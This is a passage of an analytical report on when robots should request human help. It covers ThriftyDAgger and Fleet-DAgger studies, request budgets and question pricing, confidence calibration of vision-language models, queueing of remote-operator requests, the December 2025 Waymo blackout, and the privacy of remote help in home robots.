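The request budget did little to limit how long the person worked. The person controlled the robot for 4,153 of the 10,000 training steps, or 42 percent. The table compares ThriftyDAgger with three other methods and counts only successful training episodes. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger request help when they predict that the robot's action would differ too much from a person's. With HG-DAgger, the person watches and decides when to step in.

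| Method | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Success without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger required less human work than SafeDAgger only if each switch took more than about 8 timesteps. It required less than LazyDAgger did only if each switch took more than about 52 timesteps, which is half of a typical successful episode. The extra human work produced a better robot, but a maker who read only "1 percent" would expect far less work.

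### Ten people and three robots

Hoque and colleagues also had 10 people supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task. Participants played a card-matching game. When a chime signaled that a robot needed help, they took control of it, dealt with any others that were waiting, and went back to the cards. With HG-DAgger, they didn't play the game because they had to watch all three robots. Each session lasted 350 timesteps, or about ten minutes for the methods in which the robot asks for help.

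| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 22.1 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 3.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | 17.7 | 20.9 | – | 33.0 |
| Seconds spent controlling robots | 448 | 415 | 533 | 365 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people found 58 percent more card pairs and the robots completed 80 percent more tasks than with the next best method. Participants reported less mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. With SafeDAgger, they felt that the robot kept asking for help in very similar situations.

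Part of ThriftyDAgger's advantage may come from how the researchers set the other methods' thresholds. SafeDAgger's threshold, taken from its original paper, marked about 20 percent of states as unsafe. A fairer comparison of the tests would give every method the same intervention budget.

The study also shows that a low request rate can still create a lot of work. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots requested help at about 1 percent of the steps they controlled, yet participants spent 58 percent of the session controlling robots.

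### Ranking robots when supervisors are scarce

In a large fleet, more robots may need help than there are supervisors. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot a priority score and sends each free supervisor to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. Each supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching.

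The preferred ranking puts robots that can't continue without a physical reset first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots likely to need a reset soon. At the start of training, however, it leaves stuck robots idle, because a robot that has learned little will soon get stuck again after a reset, and the supervisors' time is better spent teaching.

They judge a ranking by its return on human effort:

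return = (people / robots) × completed tasks / (1 + human time)

Human time is measured in hundreds of timesteps, and the 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero. If 10 people spend 20,000 timesteps helping 100 robots complete 1,000 tasks, the return is 0.1 × 1,000 / 201, or about 0.5. Completing the same number of tasks with half the help would nearly double the return.

In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, this ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of other methods. The supervisors were fully trained programs that never got tired or confused. The advantage over assigning supervisors at random, with similar total supervision time, depended on the task. After training, robots from the ranking method completed 771 runs of a walking task without further teaching, compared with 746 for random assignment. Random assignment did better when a robot hand had to turn a cube,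 with 7,360 completed tasks compared with 6,033.

Hoque and colleagues then ran an experiment with four real robot arms, which two people taught over the internet to push a cube. The preferred ranking again performed best, but only by a small margin. They suggest the margin was small partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. A policy trained on those choices looks uncertain even when any choice would work, which leads to false help requests.

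Adding supervisors helped only up to a point. In the two simulated walking tasks, the number of successes was very similar with 25 and 50 supervisors, and the return was highest with 10. A single supervisor spent all their time on resets because the robots failed faster than one person could reset them.

The model assumes that all supervisors are equally good, always understand the situation and switch between robots instantly. The last assumption removes the delay that is a main part of the supervisor's burden in the *ThriftyDAgger* formula. A broken glass also lowers the return only through lost tasks and reset time. Hoque and colleagues mention minimizing failures as another possible goal where safety is critical. In a kitchen, that would mean helping a robot that is about to drop something before one that has already stopped safely.

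### A fixed budget on a bad day

A budget becomes risky when the maker keeps adjusting thresholds to hold the request rate constant. Suppose the table-clearing fleet is allowed 10 requests per 200 episodes, and its monitor ranks episodes perfectly by how much they need help. Then a batch of worn grippers raises the number of episodes that need help from 4 to 40.

| | Ordinary day | Worn grippers |
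|---|---|---|
| Episodes that need help | 4 | 40 |
| Help requests | 10 | 10 |
| Alarm precision | 40% | 100% |
| Misses | 0 | 30 |

Operators would get as many requests as before, and none would be false any longer, so the monitor would seem to have improved. Meanwhile, 30 robots a day would carry on without the help they needed. Nobody could detect these misses from the request rate, and the rise in precision would be misleading.

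A threshold computed from all past states, like ThriftyDAgger's, would gradually rise and hide the problem. Suppose risk scores follow a bell curve, the budget is 1 percent, and the new conditions raise every score by one standard deviation. The request rate first jumps to about 9 percent, then falls to 1.9 percent once half of the recorded steps come from the new conditions, and eventually returns to 1 percent. If every step above the original threshold needed help, the robot would eventually request it at only about one in nine of those steps.

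This matters less in training, ThriftyDAgger's main purpose. A person teaching a robot has limited time, and it makes sense to spend it on the hardest 1 percent of situations. The robot should also improve with the help, which brings the scores back down. In a home, though, the budget reflects how many people are available to help, which is unrelated to how many glasses are about to fall.

Defenders of budgets can reply that operators' time is limited whether or not anyone sets a budget, so ignoring the limit would only mean requests that nobody answers. This is true, and it is a good reason to plan for the overflow. A maker can do three things:

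1. Keep some operator time in reserve for days when requests exceed the usual number.
2. Give the robot a safety stop outside the budget, with a fixed threshold that doesn't rise when requests do.
3. Count how often the score exceeds the original threshold, including when the robot makes no request.

The reserve can run out too, so the safety stop matters most, because it doesn't need a free operator. On the day with worn grippers, 30 robots might stand still, which is expensive, but everyone would know that something was wrong.

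What a robot does when its budget runs out therefore matters as much as the budget's size. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that can ask a limited number of questions and acts on its best guess once they run out. Guessing is fine when the robot is choosing which book to fetch, but if it isn't sure whether a bowl is metal, it should not put the bowl in the microwave.

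Budgets can also change with the time of day. Hoque and colleagues suggest a much lower budget at night, when fewer operators may be available. A lower budget only slows learning during training, but once the robots are deployed, it leaves more problems without help unless the maker runs fewer robots or restricts them to easier tasks at night.

### Putting a price on each question

A robot that is penalized for each question, rather than limited to a set number, can ask more often when it needs more help. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) analyze this for a robot that has just failed at a task and can either repair the problem based on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong.

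A correct repair costs 1 unit. A wrong one costs 11, because the robot has to undo it and start over. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability a, the expected cost of acting is:

a × 1 + (1 − a) × 11 = 11 − 10a

A question costs 3 units of a person's attention. The person gives the right cause 80 percent of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15 percent of the time and names a wrong cause 5 percent of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. The expected cost of asking is:

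3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10a) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5a

Acting and asking cost the same when 8.5a = 5, or a ≈ 0.588, so asking costs less if the robot's diagnosis is right less than about 59 percent of the time. At 40 percent accuracy, acting costs 7.0 and asking costs 5.4. At 80 percent, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8.

The break-even accuracy depends on the price of a question:

| Price of a question | Ask if diagnostic accuracy is below |
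|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | Never ask |

Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on how reliable the helper is. If people gave the right cause only 60 percent of the time and a wrong one 25 percent of the time, asking at a penalty of 3 would be worthwhile only below 35 percent accuracy.

The table also shows the effect of a fixed budget when more robots than usual need help. Because the number of questions can't rise, some robots have to go without help, as if the penalty for asking had increased. With a penalty of 3, a robot with 40 percent accuracy should ask, but with a penalty of 6 it should act on a diagnosis that is probably wrong. Raising the penalty is reasonable if operators are busier, but a maker should do so deliberately and compare the new penalty with the harm a wrong repair could do.

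Pricing still requires an up-to-date value of a when conditions change. A robot whose measured accuracy is 80 percent will keep acting after its true accuracy has fallen to 40 percent, at a cost of 7.0 per failure instead of 5.4. Pathak and Krishna recommend staging each kind of failure before deployment to measure accuracy, and repeating this whenever the model, the environment or the costs change. With the 25 staged failures per type that they used, an accuracy near the break-even point has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the choice between acting and asking may be little better than a guess.

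### Whether the robot's confidence can decide

A simpler rule is for the robot to ask for help whenever its confidence is low. If its confidence were reliable, it could ask about the failures it can't diagnose and handle the rest alone. Pathak and Krishna tested this with six open vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The models diagnosed failures that the researchers had caused in simulation.

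The models' confidence scores weren't good enough for deciding when to ask for help. When a grasp failed, Qwen2.5-VL gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 every time. Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when it answered that the cause couldn't be determined. Always naming the most common cause would be right 40 percent of the time, and none of the models did better when diagnosing failed grasps from camera images.

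The researchers also calculated how much the robot could save by asking for help only when its diagnosis was wrong. Using each model's best confidence measure to decide when to ask achieved none of this saving for Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Llama, 8 percent for Cosmos-Reason2, and 56 percent for Pixtral. Pixtral's best measure was the probability it assigned to its answer, while using its stated confidence achieved none of the saving.

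Telling the models the penalty for asking a question didn't help either. A robot with about 32 percent accuracy should stop asking once the penalty exceeds about 5.3 units. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral asked every time at penalties from 1 to 10, while Llama asked in only 19 to 29 percent of cases.

With confidence like this, even a calibrated robot would have to ask about nearly everything. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy for each type of failure. That method can't identify which individual failures need a question, but neither could the models in these tests. All six models were fairly small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

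A robot may also be able to get information from its own sensors at a lower cost than asking a person. A simple classifier identified the cause of 99 percent of failed grasps from the robot's force and gripper data, while no image classifier exceeded 55 percent. When Qwen2.5-VL received a ten-line text summary of the force data along with the images, its accuracy rose from 31 to 51 percent. If reading the sensors costs 0.5 units, this improvement reduces the expected cost from about 7.9 to 6.4 units. Asking a person would still be less costly at 3 units per request, but not at 6.

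Asking also depends on the robot understanding the answer. The researchers' simulated person normally named the cause in words close to the robot's list of options. When the person gave the same information more naturally, for example by mentioning that the object kept sliding out of the fingers, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy after asking fell from 79 to 54 percent. At that accuracy, asking a question with a cost of 3 brings the total cost to about 8.6, compared with 7.9 for acting on the model's own diagnosis of a failed grasp.

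### A score that charges for questions

To compare robots that ask different numbers of questions, He and colleagues combine accuracy and questions in one number:

clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + ask rate)

Accuracy is the share of steps in which the robot gave the right help, and the ask rate is the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 60 percent of the time and never asks scores 0.60, the same as one that is right 90 percent of the time and asks at every other step (0.90 / 1.5 = 0.60).

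The utility is S / (T + K), where S is the number of correct actions, T the number of steps and K the number of questions. One more question that adds g correct actions on average raises the utility only if g is greater than the current utility. Questions therefore have to help a better robot more to be worth asking. They must raise the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points for a robot that scores 0.3, and by more than 80 points for one that scores 0.8.

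This score can favour robots that ask too little. A robot that asks at every step and is always right scores 0.50, less than one that never asks and is wrong 49 percent of the time. Help raised the share of correct plans by 25 percentage points for KnowNo's office-kitchen robot, and most families would probably prefer the robot that asked. But if each help request counts as one question, asking lowers the robot's score from 0.62 to 0.52.

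The formula also gives every mistake the same weight, whether the robot fetches the wrong book or puts metal in a microwave. He and colleagues acknowledge that it weights every question equally too. The formula is useful for comparing two robots with similar accuracy in a harmless task, but a maker shouldn't use it to set a safety threshold.

PACT's robot can remember the answer to a question and use it again. If asking where the mugs go raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points at each of the next five dinners, the question adds one correct action on average. That is enough to raise any utility below 1, although the utility for the first day alone would fall.

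He and colleagues tested several ways of deciding when to ask, using five simulated homes and ten simulated people, with each day divided into 12 hourly steps. Versions that could ask generally gave better help than versions that couldn't. The version that learned from a few examples in its prompt was highly accurate but asked most often. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded good help and penalized questions, was also accurate and asked fewer questions. Because the people were simulated, these results don't show how real people would react after several days of questions.

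### Learning when help is useful

A request is worth little if the person can't help, or if the robot would have recovered anyway. Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained an alert policy at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, to account for both possibilities (*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, 2026). Their robot explores an area on its own, and an operator can help by placing a waypoint on its map.

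The policy learned from 134 simulated missions. It estimates how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with a person's help. During training, it earned a reward of 1 for each step in which the explored area grew and lost 1 otherwise. An alert that led to useful help earned between 6 and 11, depending on the progress that followed. An alert lost 1 if the help achieved nothing, or if nobody helped and the robot made progress anyway. The rewards don't separately account for the operator's time, so the policy learns to avoid useless alerts but doesn't learn to avoid useful ones that come at a bad moment.

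The researchers compared the learned policy with two fixed rules. One raised an alert when the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, and the other when the explored area hadn't grown for 10 seconds. Twenty participants each supervised a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in three 10-minute outdoor sessions. One session had no alerts, one used the fixed rules and one used the learned policy, in random order. Throughout, participants also checked whether the robot had labelled objects correctly.

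| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts leading to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The differences in explored area, number of alerts, useful help and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in recovery time and trust were not. Participants rated both kinds of alert about equally useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that participants still trusted the fixed rules because the rules reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot standing still.

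Workload was highest with no alerts, because participants had to keep checking the robot themselves. Even a monitor that is wrong about half the time can therefore save an operator effort. The learned policy saved more effort, mostly by cutting useless alerts. Multiplying the averages gives about 9 useless and 8 useful alerts per session with the fixed rules, compared with about 4 useless and 7 useful alerts with the learned policy.

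The gap between 47 and 63 percent may overstate the improvement. An alert counted as successful if a person stepped in and the robot made progress before the next alert or the end of the session. With fewer alerts, the robot had longer to make that progress, about 56 seconds on average instead of 35. The robot also explored 14 percent more area than with the fixed rules, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts alerts.

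The real-world test also didn't include stronger competitors. In simulation, the learned policy explored more area than the fixed rules, and a simpler learning method called LinUCB achieved 59 to 77 percent of that gain. A robot maker may get much of the benefit by using LinUCB instead.

The participants were mostly novices, and they did one task at one site. The researchers couldn't use the logs to compare different types of failure, so fewer alerts could hide more misses of a particular kind. A miss also did little harm in this study, since a stuck robot only lost time.

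The policy raises more alerts when help is predicted to be useful and fewer when it isn't. This is sensible for a robot stuck in a passage. But if past operators have been poor at helping when a home robot is about to drop a pan of hot oil, the policy could learn not to raise an alert. The robot would still need a safety stop that doesn't depend on whether anyone can help.

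## What stops and help requests cost in operation

The cost rule for setting thresholds used a flat $2 for every false stop. In operation, the cost varies with how long a person takes to answer, how long the robot waits, what work it misses, how much effort the restart takes, and whether the stop spoils the task. The waiting time depends on how many other robots are asking for help.

### The cost of one request

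Suppose the table-clearing robot stops with a plate in its gripper and calls a remote operator. It waits until an operator is free, the operator looks at the scene and answers, and someone in the house moves a chair so that the robot can start again. Occasionally the stop spoils the task, for example because the dishwasher starts without the plates. The cost is then:

cost per robot-hour = N × [P × (h + r) + V × (q + h + r) + s × K]

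| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Help requests per robot-hour | 2 |
| P | Cost of a minute of a person's time | $0.50 |
| h | Minutes to answer | 1 |
| r | Minutes of restart work | 0.5 |
| V | Value of a minute of the robot's work | $0.20 |
| q | Minutes the robot waits for an answer | 2.3 |
| s | Chance that the stop spoils the task | 1% |
| K | Cost of a spoiled task | $20 |

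With these made-up figures, each request costs $0.75 in people's time, $0.76 in lost robot time and $0.20 in spoiled tasks, or $1.71 in total. That comes to $3.42 per robot-hour, more than a quarter of the $12 of work the robot could do in an hour. A needless request costs as much as a necessary one but brings no benefit. Return on human effort, the measure used to rank robots for help, reflects lost robot time only through the number of completed tasks.

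The figure of 50 cents a minute is too low if it comes from an hourly wage of $30, because a company also pays operators while they wait or rest. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, describes shifts that last 8 hours and 15 minutes and include 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work. If a company pays $30 an hour for the whole shift and its operators spend five-sixths of their active time answering requests, each minute of answering costs about 72 cents.

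### How many robots one person can handle

Roboticists call the number of robots one person can handle *fan-out*. The usual estimate is:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. A robot that works for 29 minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out (the number of such robots one operator can handle) of 30, so two operators should be able to handle 60.

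This estimate assumes that robots call one at a time and only when they need help. Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues dropped the second assumption in *False Alarm Demand* (2009). Their measure, false alarm demand, describes how false alarms affect the performance of a team of people and robots. They used it to extend an earlier model by Jacob Crandall to cases where false alarms and misses are common.

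Suppose each robot has one real problem an hour, which takes a minute to fix. Counting only real problems gives a fan-out of 60. If each robot also raises one false alarm an hour, which also takes a minute to handle, the true fan-out is 30. If an operator can dismiss a false alarm in 20 seconds, each robot needs 80 seconds of attention an hour and the fan-out is 45.

Misses distort the estimate in the other direction. A robot that fails without calling anyone takes up none of the operator's time, so fan-out appears to rise as the robots do worse. A company that reports fan-out should therefore also report how well the robots perform.

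Elara and colleagues tested their model with real and simulated humanoid soccer robots. A person either steered the robot directly or chose points for it to walk to. In both modes, false alarm demand and robot performance largely matched the model's predictions. Where false alarms were common, the extended model predicted performance better than the older one. *False Alarm Metrics for Human-Robot Interactions in Service Robots* (Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2010) applied related measures to a home service robot and used an extended detection curve to classify robots by risk.

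These experiments support correcting fan-out for false alarms. However, they are old, and their false alarms came from faulty interactions between people and robots. A learned policy whose monitor calls for help too easily might produce a different pattern of interruptions. The first assumption, that robots take turns, also remains a problem and can matter more in a busy fleet.

### Two operators and 50 robots

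Suppose two operators look after 50 robots. If each robot makes two requests an hour and each answer takes one minute on average, the operators have 100 minutes of work an hour and 120 minutes between them to do it. This load looks manageable, since 50 robots is within the fan-out limit of 60.

But requests come at random moments, and some take longer than others. The standard model for this situation is Erlang C, which engineers first developed for telephone exchanges. It assumes random arrivals and handling times that vary widely around their average. For two operators, the formulas are short:

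chance of waiting = 2ρ² / (1 + ρ)

mean wait = chance of waiting / (2μ − λ)

λ is the number of requests per minute, μ is the number each operator can answer per minute, and ρ = λ / (2μ) is the share of time each operator is busy. With 100 requests an hour, λ is 1.67 and ρ is 0.83. A request has a 76 percent chance of waiting, and the mean wait is 0.76 / 0.33, or about 2.3 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Time operators are busy | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
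|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42% | 25% | 13 seconds |
| 100 | 83% | 76% | 2.3 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 88% | 5.3 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | Near certain | Keeps growing |

Removing half of the 100 requests cuts the mean wait from 2.3 minutes to about 13 seconds. If that half was needless, robots with real problems were waiting, on average, more than ten times as long as necessary. Someone who reviews false alarms one at a time will miss this delay, because it affects other robots.

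In the cost formula, halving the requests cuts the cost per robot-hour by 62 percent, from $3.42 to about $1.29. The company would save less if it kept paying both operators for the whole hour. Hiring a third operator would also cut the wait to about 13 seconds, so removing the needless requests is worth roughly one operator's wages per shift.

Operators could instead answer the most important requests first. If they could always tell which requests were necessary, those requests would wait 39 seconds on average, down from 2.3 minutes, and the needless ones would wait 3.9 minutes. The 39-second wait is still three times what it would be without needless requests, because an operator who is already answering a needless request has to finish it first. In practice, operators often can't tell which requests are necessary until they look at them.

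Erlang C somewhat overestimates waits for a fleet this small, because it assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many robots are waiting, but a stopped robot usually can't make another request. If each robot makes two requests per hour of running time, the mean waits become about 68 seconds with all the requests and 11 seconds with half of them, so the needless requests still make the others wait about six times as long.

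### When every robot asks at once

Requests don't arrive independently, which is a much more serious problem. Robots in a fleet usually run the same software with the same threshold, so a condition that makes one ask for help will probably make the others ask too. A supermarket might give away an unusual cup at Christmas, or a software update might raise every monitor's score. If all 50 robots ask at the same moment, two operators need 25 minutes to answer them, and robots wait 12 minutes on average. A company that planned staffing from the average request rate would have no reason to expect such delays.

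On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, confirms that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. The post also says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

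Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. Some lights were out as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. This is the sequence to expect from a queue that keeps up with demand until it nears capacity, although worsening traffic may also have contributed.

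Over those 11 hours, the 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, which is nearly two stops per car and at least 53 hours of standing still in total. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both mistake Waymo's count of stops for a count of cars and refer to more than 1,500 robotaxis.

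The requests about dark lights correctly flagged an unusual condition, but most were probably false as predictions of failure, since Waymo says its cars handled dark lights correctly in the vast majority of cases. The company also reports that over 96 percent of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of those cars may have driven on only because an agent had answered, so this figure doesn't show that the requests were needless.

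Waiting cars can also block other cars, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted of some robotaxis. One unanswered request can then lead to more, an effect that no standard queue model includes. An agent may also have to free a particular car first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

Much of the cost fell on people who had nothing to do with Waymo. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists several examples:

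- Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. One of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.
- A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to spend time moving a car out of the way.
- Immobilized cars blocked public transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, and one vehicle lost 41 minutes.

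SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers the count too low because its staff were busy with the emergency, and it cautions that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage using its records. Even so, the ambulance alone shows that the total harm from a stopped robot can be much greater than the company's own losses. A maker that includes only its own losses in the formula will accept too many stops in places where a stationary robot can block somebody.

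Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems mostly right, since the cars did what their designers intended, and Waymo kept sending them into an area where they were likely to ask for help. But the rule for when to ask was also a design decision, and a rule that creates little work for the agents with 50 cars can overwhelm them with 800. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

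Waymo says it can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces help requests. It says it has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said they had created a system for prioritizing problems and improved staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that they did not say how many staff were added.

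Marking a region solves this problem well because one decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. It also gives the cars better information, which is safer than raising the threshold for asking, though a company under commercial pressure may do both. But the regional marking and the alert are designed for dark traffic lights, so they would help less in an earthquake or a flood, when the cars might ask about blocked roads instead.

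Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a more general safeguard. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of available robotaxis, brings in more staff or moves requests to another center. Reducing the number of cars limits the queue whatever caused it, but works best if done early, since cars that have already stopped can't easily leave. In San Francisco, most reports of problems came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

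### What companies disclose about remote staff

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need remote help. All seven refused to tell him, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that the numbers would be misleading because companies don't measure them in a standard way. The lack of a standard is a real problem, but it is a better reason to agree on a definition than to withhold the numbers.

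The clearest public figure comes from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The company provides both numbers, and neither is independently verified in its post. The ratio also needs some care:

- It compares agents on duty with all the cars Waymo owns, including any that are parked or charging. The number of active cars per agent is lower.
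- KQED reports that Waymo "employs" 70 remote operators, but 70 is the number on duty. Keeping 70 people at work around the clock takes about 294 people working 40 hours a week.
- The 70 include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police, so fewer than 70 answer routine questions.

The figures are also out of date. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the company had around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October. The ratio could have risen or fallen since February, depending on how many agents Waymo has added. At the March hearing, the company's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

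Waymo's February figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars received. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. With over 400,000 rides a week, that is at most about 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. The cars also drove about 340 miles for each agent-hour. So agents can't have been steering every car remotely, but these figures don't show how often the cars requested help. At ten seconds per answer, 1.8 minutes would be enough for more than ten answers per ride.

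Cars may also send many more requests than agents answer. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that its cars send requests even in some situations where they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent replies. Such requests have little effect on operation, since the car doesn't have to wait. At the dark traffic lights, however, cars stayed where they were until an agent had dealt with their requests. A single reported request rate would therefore not separate requests that delay the car from those that don't.

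The companies also give their remote staff different powers, so a "request" doesn't mean the same thing at each.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Figures disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Give advice that the car can reject | About 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars |
| Tesla | Give advice and commands, and as a last resort drive the car at up to 10 mph | No ratio or request rate |
| Zoox | Suggest a path that the car can reject | No ratio or request rate |
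| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Share of requests about unusual static obstacles |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | No ratio or request rate |
| Aurora | Give advice to driverless trucks | No ratio or request rate |

Motional says that help with unusual static obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now makes up about 6 percent. This suggests that its cars have become much better at getting around obstacles, but it doesn't show that they ask for help less often overall. The share could have dropped because obstacle requests fell or because other requests rose.

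Regulators can also set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* states that China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule it has since loosened. A required ratio reflects the regulator's caution and is weak evidence of how often the cars need help.

Figures for how long stopped cars waited for advice, on ordinary days and on the worst day of the year, would be more useful to regulators than figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between a car and an agent. Markey's office focuses heavily on latency, which Waymo says is typically 150 milliseconds one way for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Latency matters if a remote person has to steer or brake, but an extra tenth of a second is trivial for a stopped car that may spend minutes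 in a queue for advice.

California's utilities commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a driverless car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that it sometimes takes an expert review to tell whether the help was necessary. The objection is correct, and it applies to any count of false alarms, but a city can still use the number and length of stops to plan for emergencies. State law also requires companies, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. During the outage, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line.

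### Remote staff for home robots

Home robots currently rely far more on people. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a Tau Robotics pilot program in San Francisco, open to 1,000 households. For $30 an hour, a humanoid robot vacuums, wipes kitchen counters and takes out the trash. Remote technicians supervise it through virtual-reality goggles and take over when it gets stuck. Chief executive Alexander Koch said that mostly humans currently direct where it vacuums.

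At that price, one technician per robot would be hard to sustain, since a wage of $30 an hour would use up the entire fee. Tau says each robot costs $50,000 to make, which adds $10 an hour if it lasts 5,000 hours of cleaning. With four robots per technician, the wage falls to $7.50 per robot-hour, but robots may then have to wait for help. Koch also says that technicians watch to keep people and robots from getting too close. Someone who has to watch continuously can't look after as many robots as someone who only answers requests. Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029, but that is an untested company estimate.

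According to Smartmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, owners of 1X's humanoid home robot, NEO, schedule sessions in which a 1X employee in the United States guides the robot through a task it hasn't learned. In an early demonstration for journalists, a person controlled all of the robot's movements, and folding one piece of clothing took two minutes. At a wage of $30 an hour, the labor would cost $1 per garment. Because owners book these sessions in advance, the number of sessions wouldn't be comparable with a robotaxi's request rate.

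Both companies' robots can learn from the help they receive, a benefit the cost formula leaves out. In Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, Bernt Børnich says that when NEO's own model fails, a remote operator takes over and produces very high-quality training data. An expensive session may therefore be worthwhile if it prevents many later requests. After a false alarm, when the robot would have succeeded anyway, the operator's demonstration probably teaches it little about the task, although a record that the alarm was false could still improve the monitor.

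### Letting a stranger see the kitchen

Remote help also reduces the household's privacy. A remote technician who can see well enough to pick up a mug can also read the letter next to it. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that such cameras could capture receipts and bills. Tau records video to train its models, and Koch responds that the company has full control over its data. That may reduce the risk of outsiders obtaining the video, but it doesn't limit what the company's own technicians see.

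Robotaxi companies can avoid much of this problem. Motional, for example, lets its remote agents use the cameras outside the car but not those in the cabin. A home robot's maker can't separate work views from private ones so easily, because the robot works inside the private space.

NEO's maker, 1X, offers several protections. The employee can't connect until the owner lets them in by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change color during the session. 1X also promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. Smartmania points out that blurring people doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it may not enter.

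Requiring the owner's permission also makes some help requests take much longer to resolve. If the table-clearing robot stops at 2 p.m. and the owner doesn't see the message until 6, the robot waits four hours, even if operators are free. These delays make it even more important that the robot can stop safely without human help.

A false alarm makes the loss of privacy especially hard to justify, because a stranger looks into the home for no reason. A robot that clears the table three times a day and raises false alarms in 5 percent of normal episodes would cause this about 55 times a year. Its maker could send the operator a single cropped image of the two mugs instead of live video of the whole kitchen, or ask the owner first. The operator could answer many simple questions from the cropped image, but wouldn't see a child standing beside the robot.

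## Alarm fatigue among robot operators
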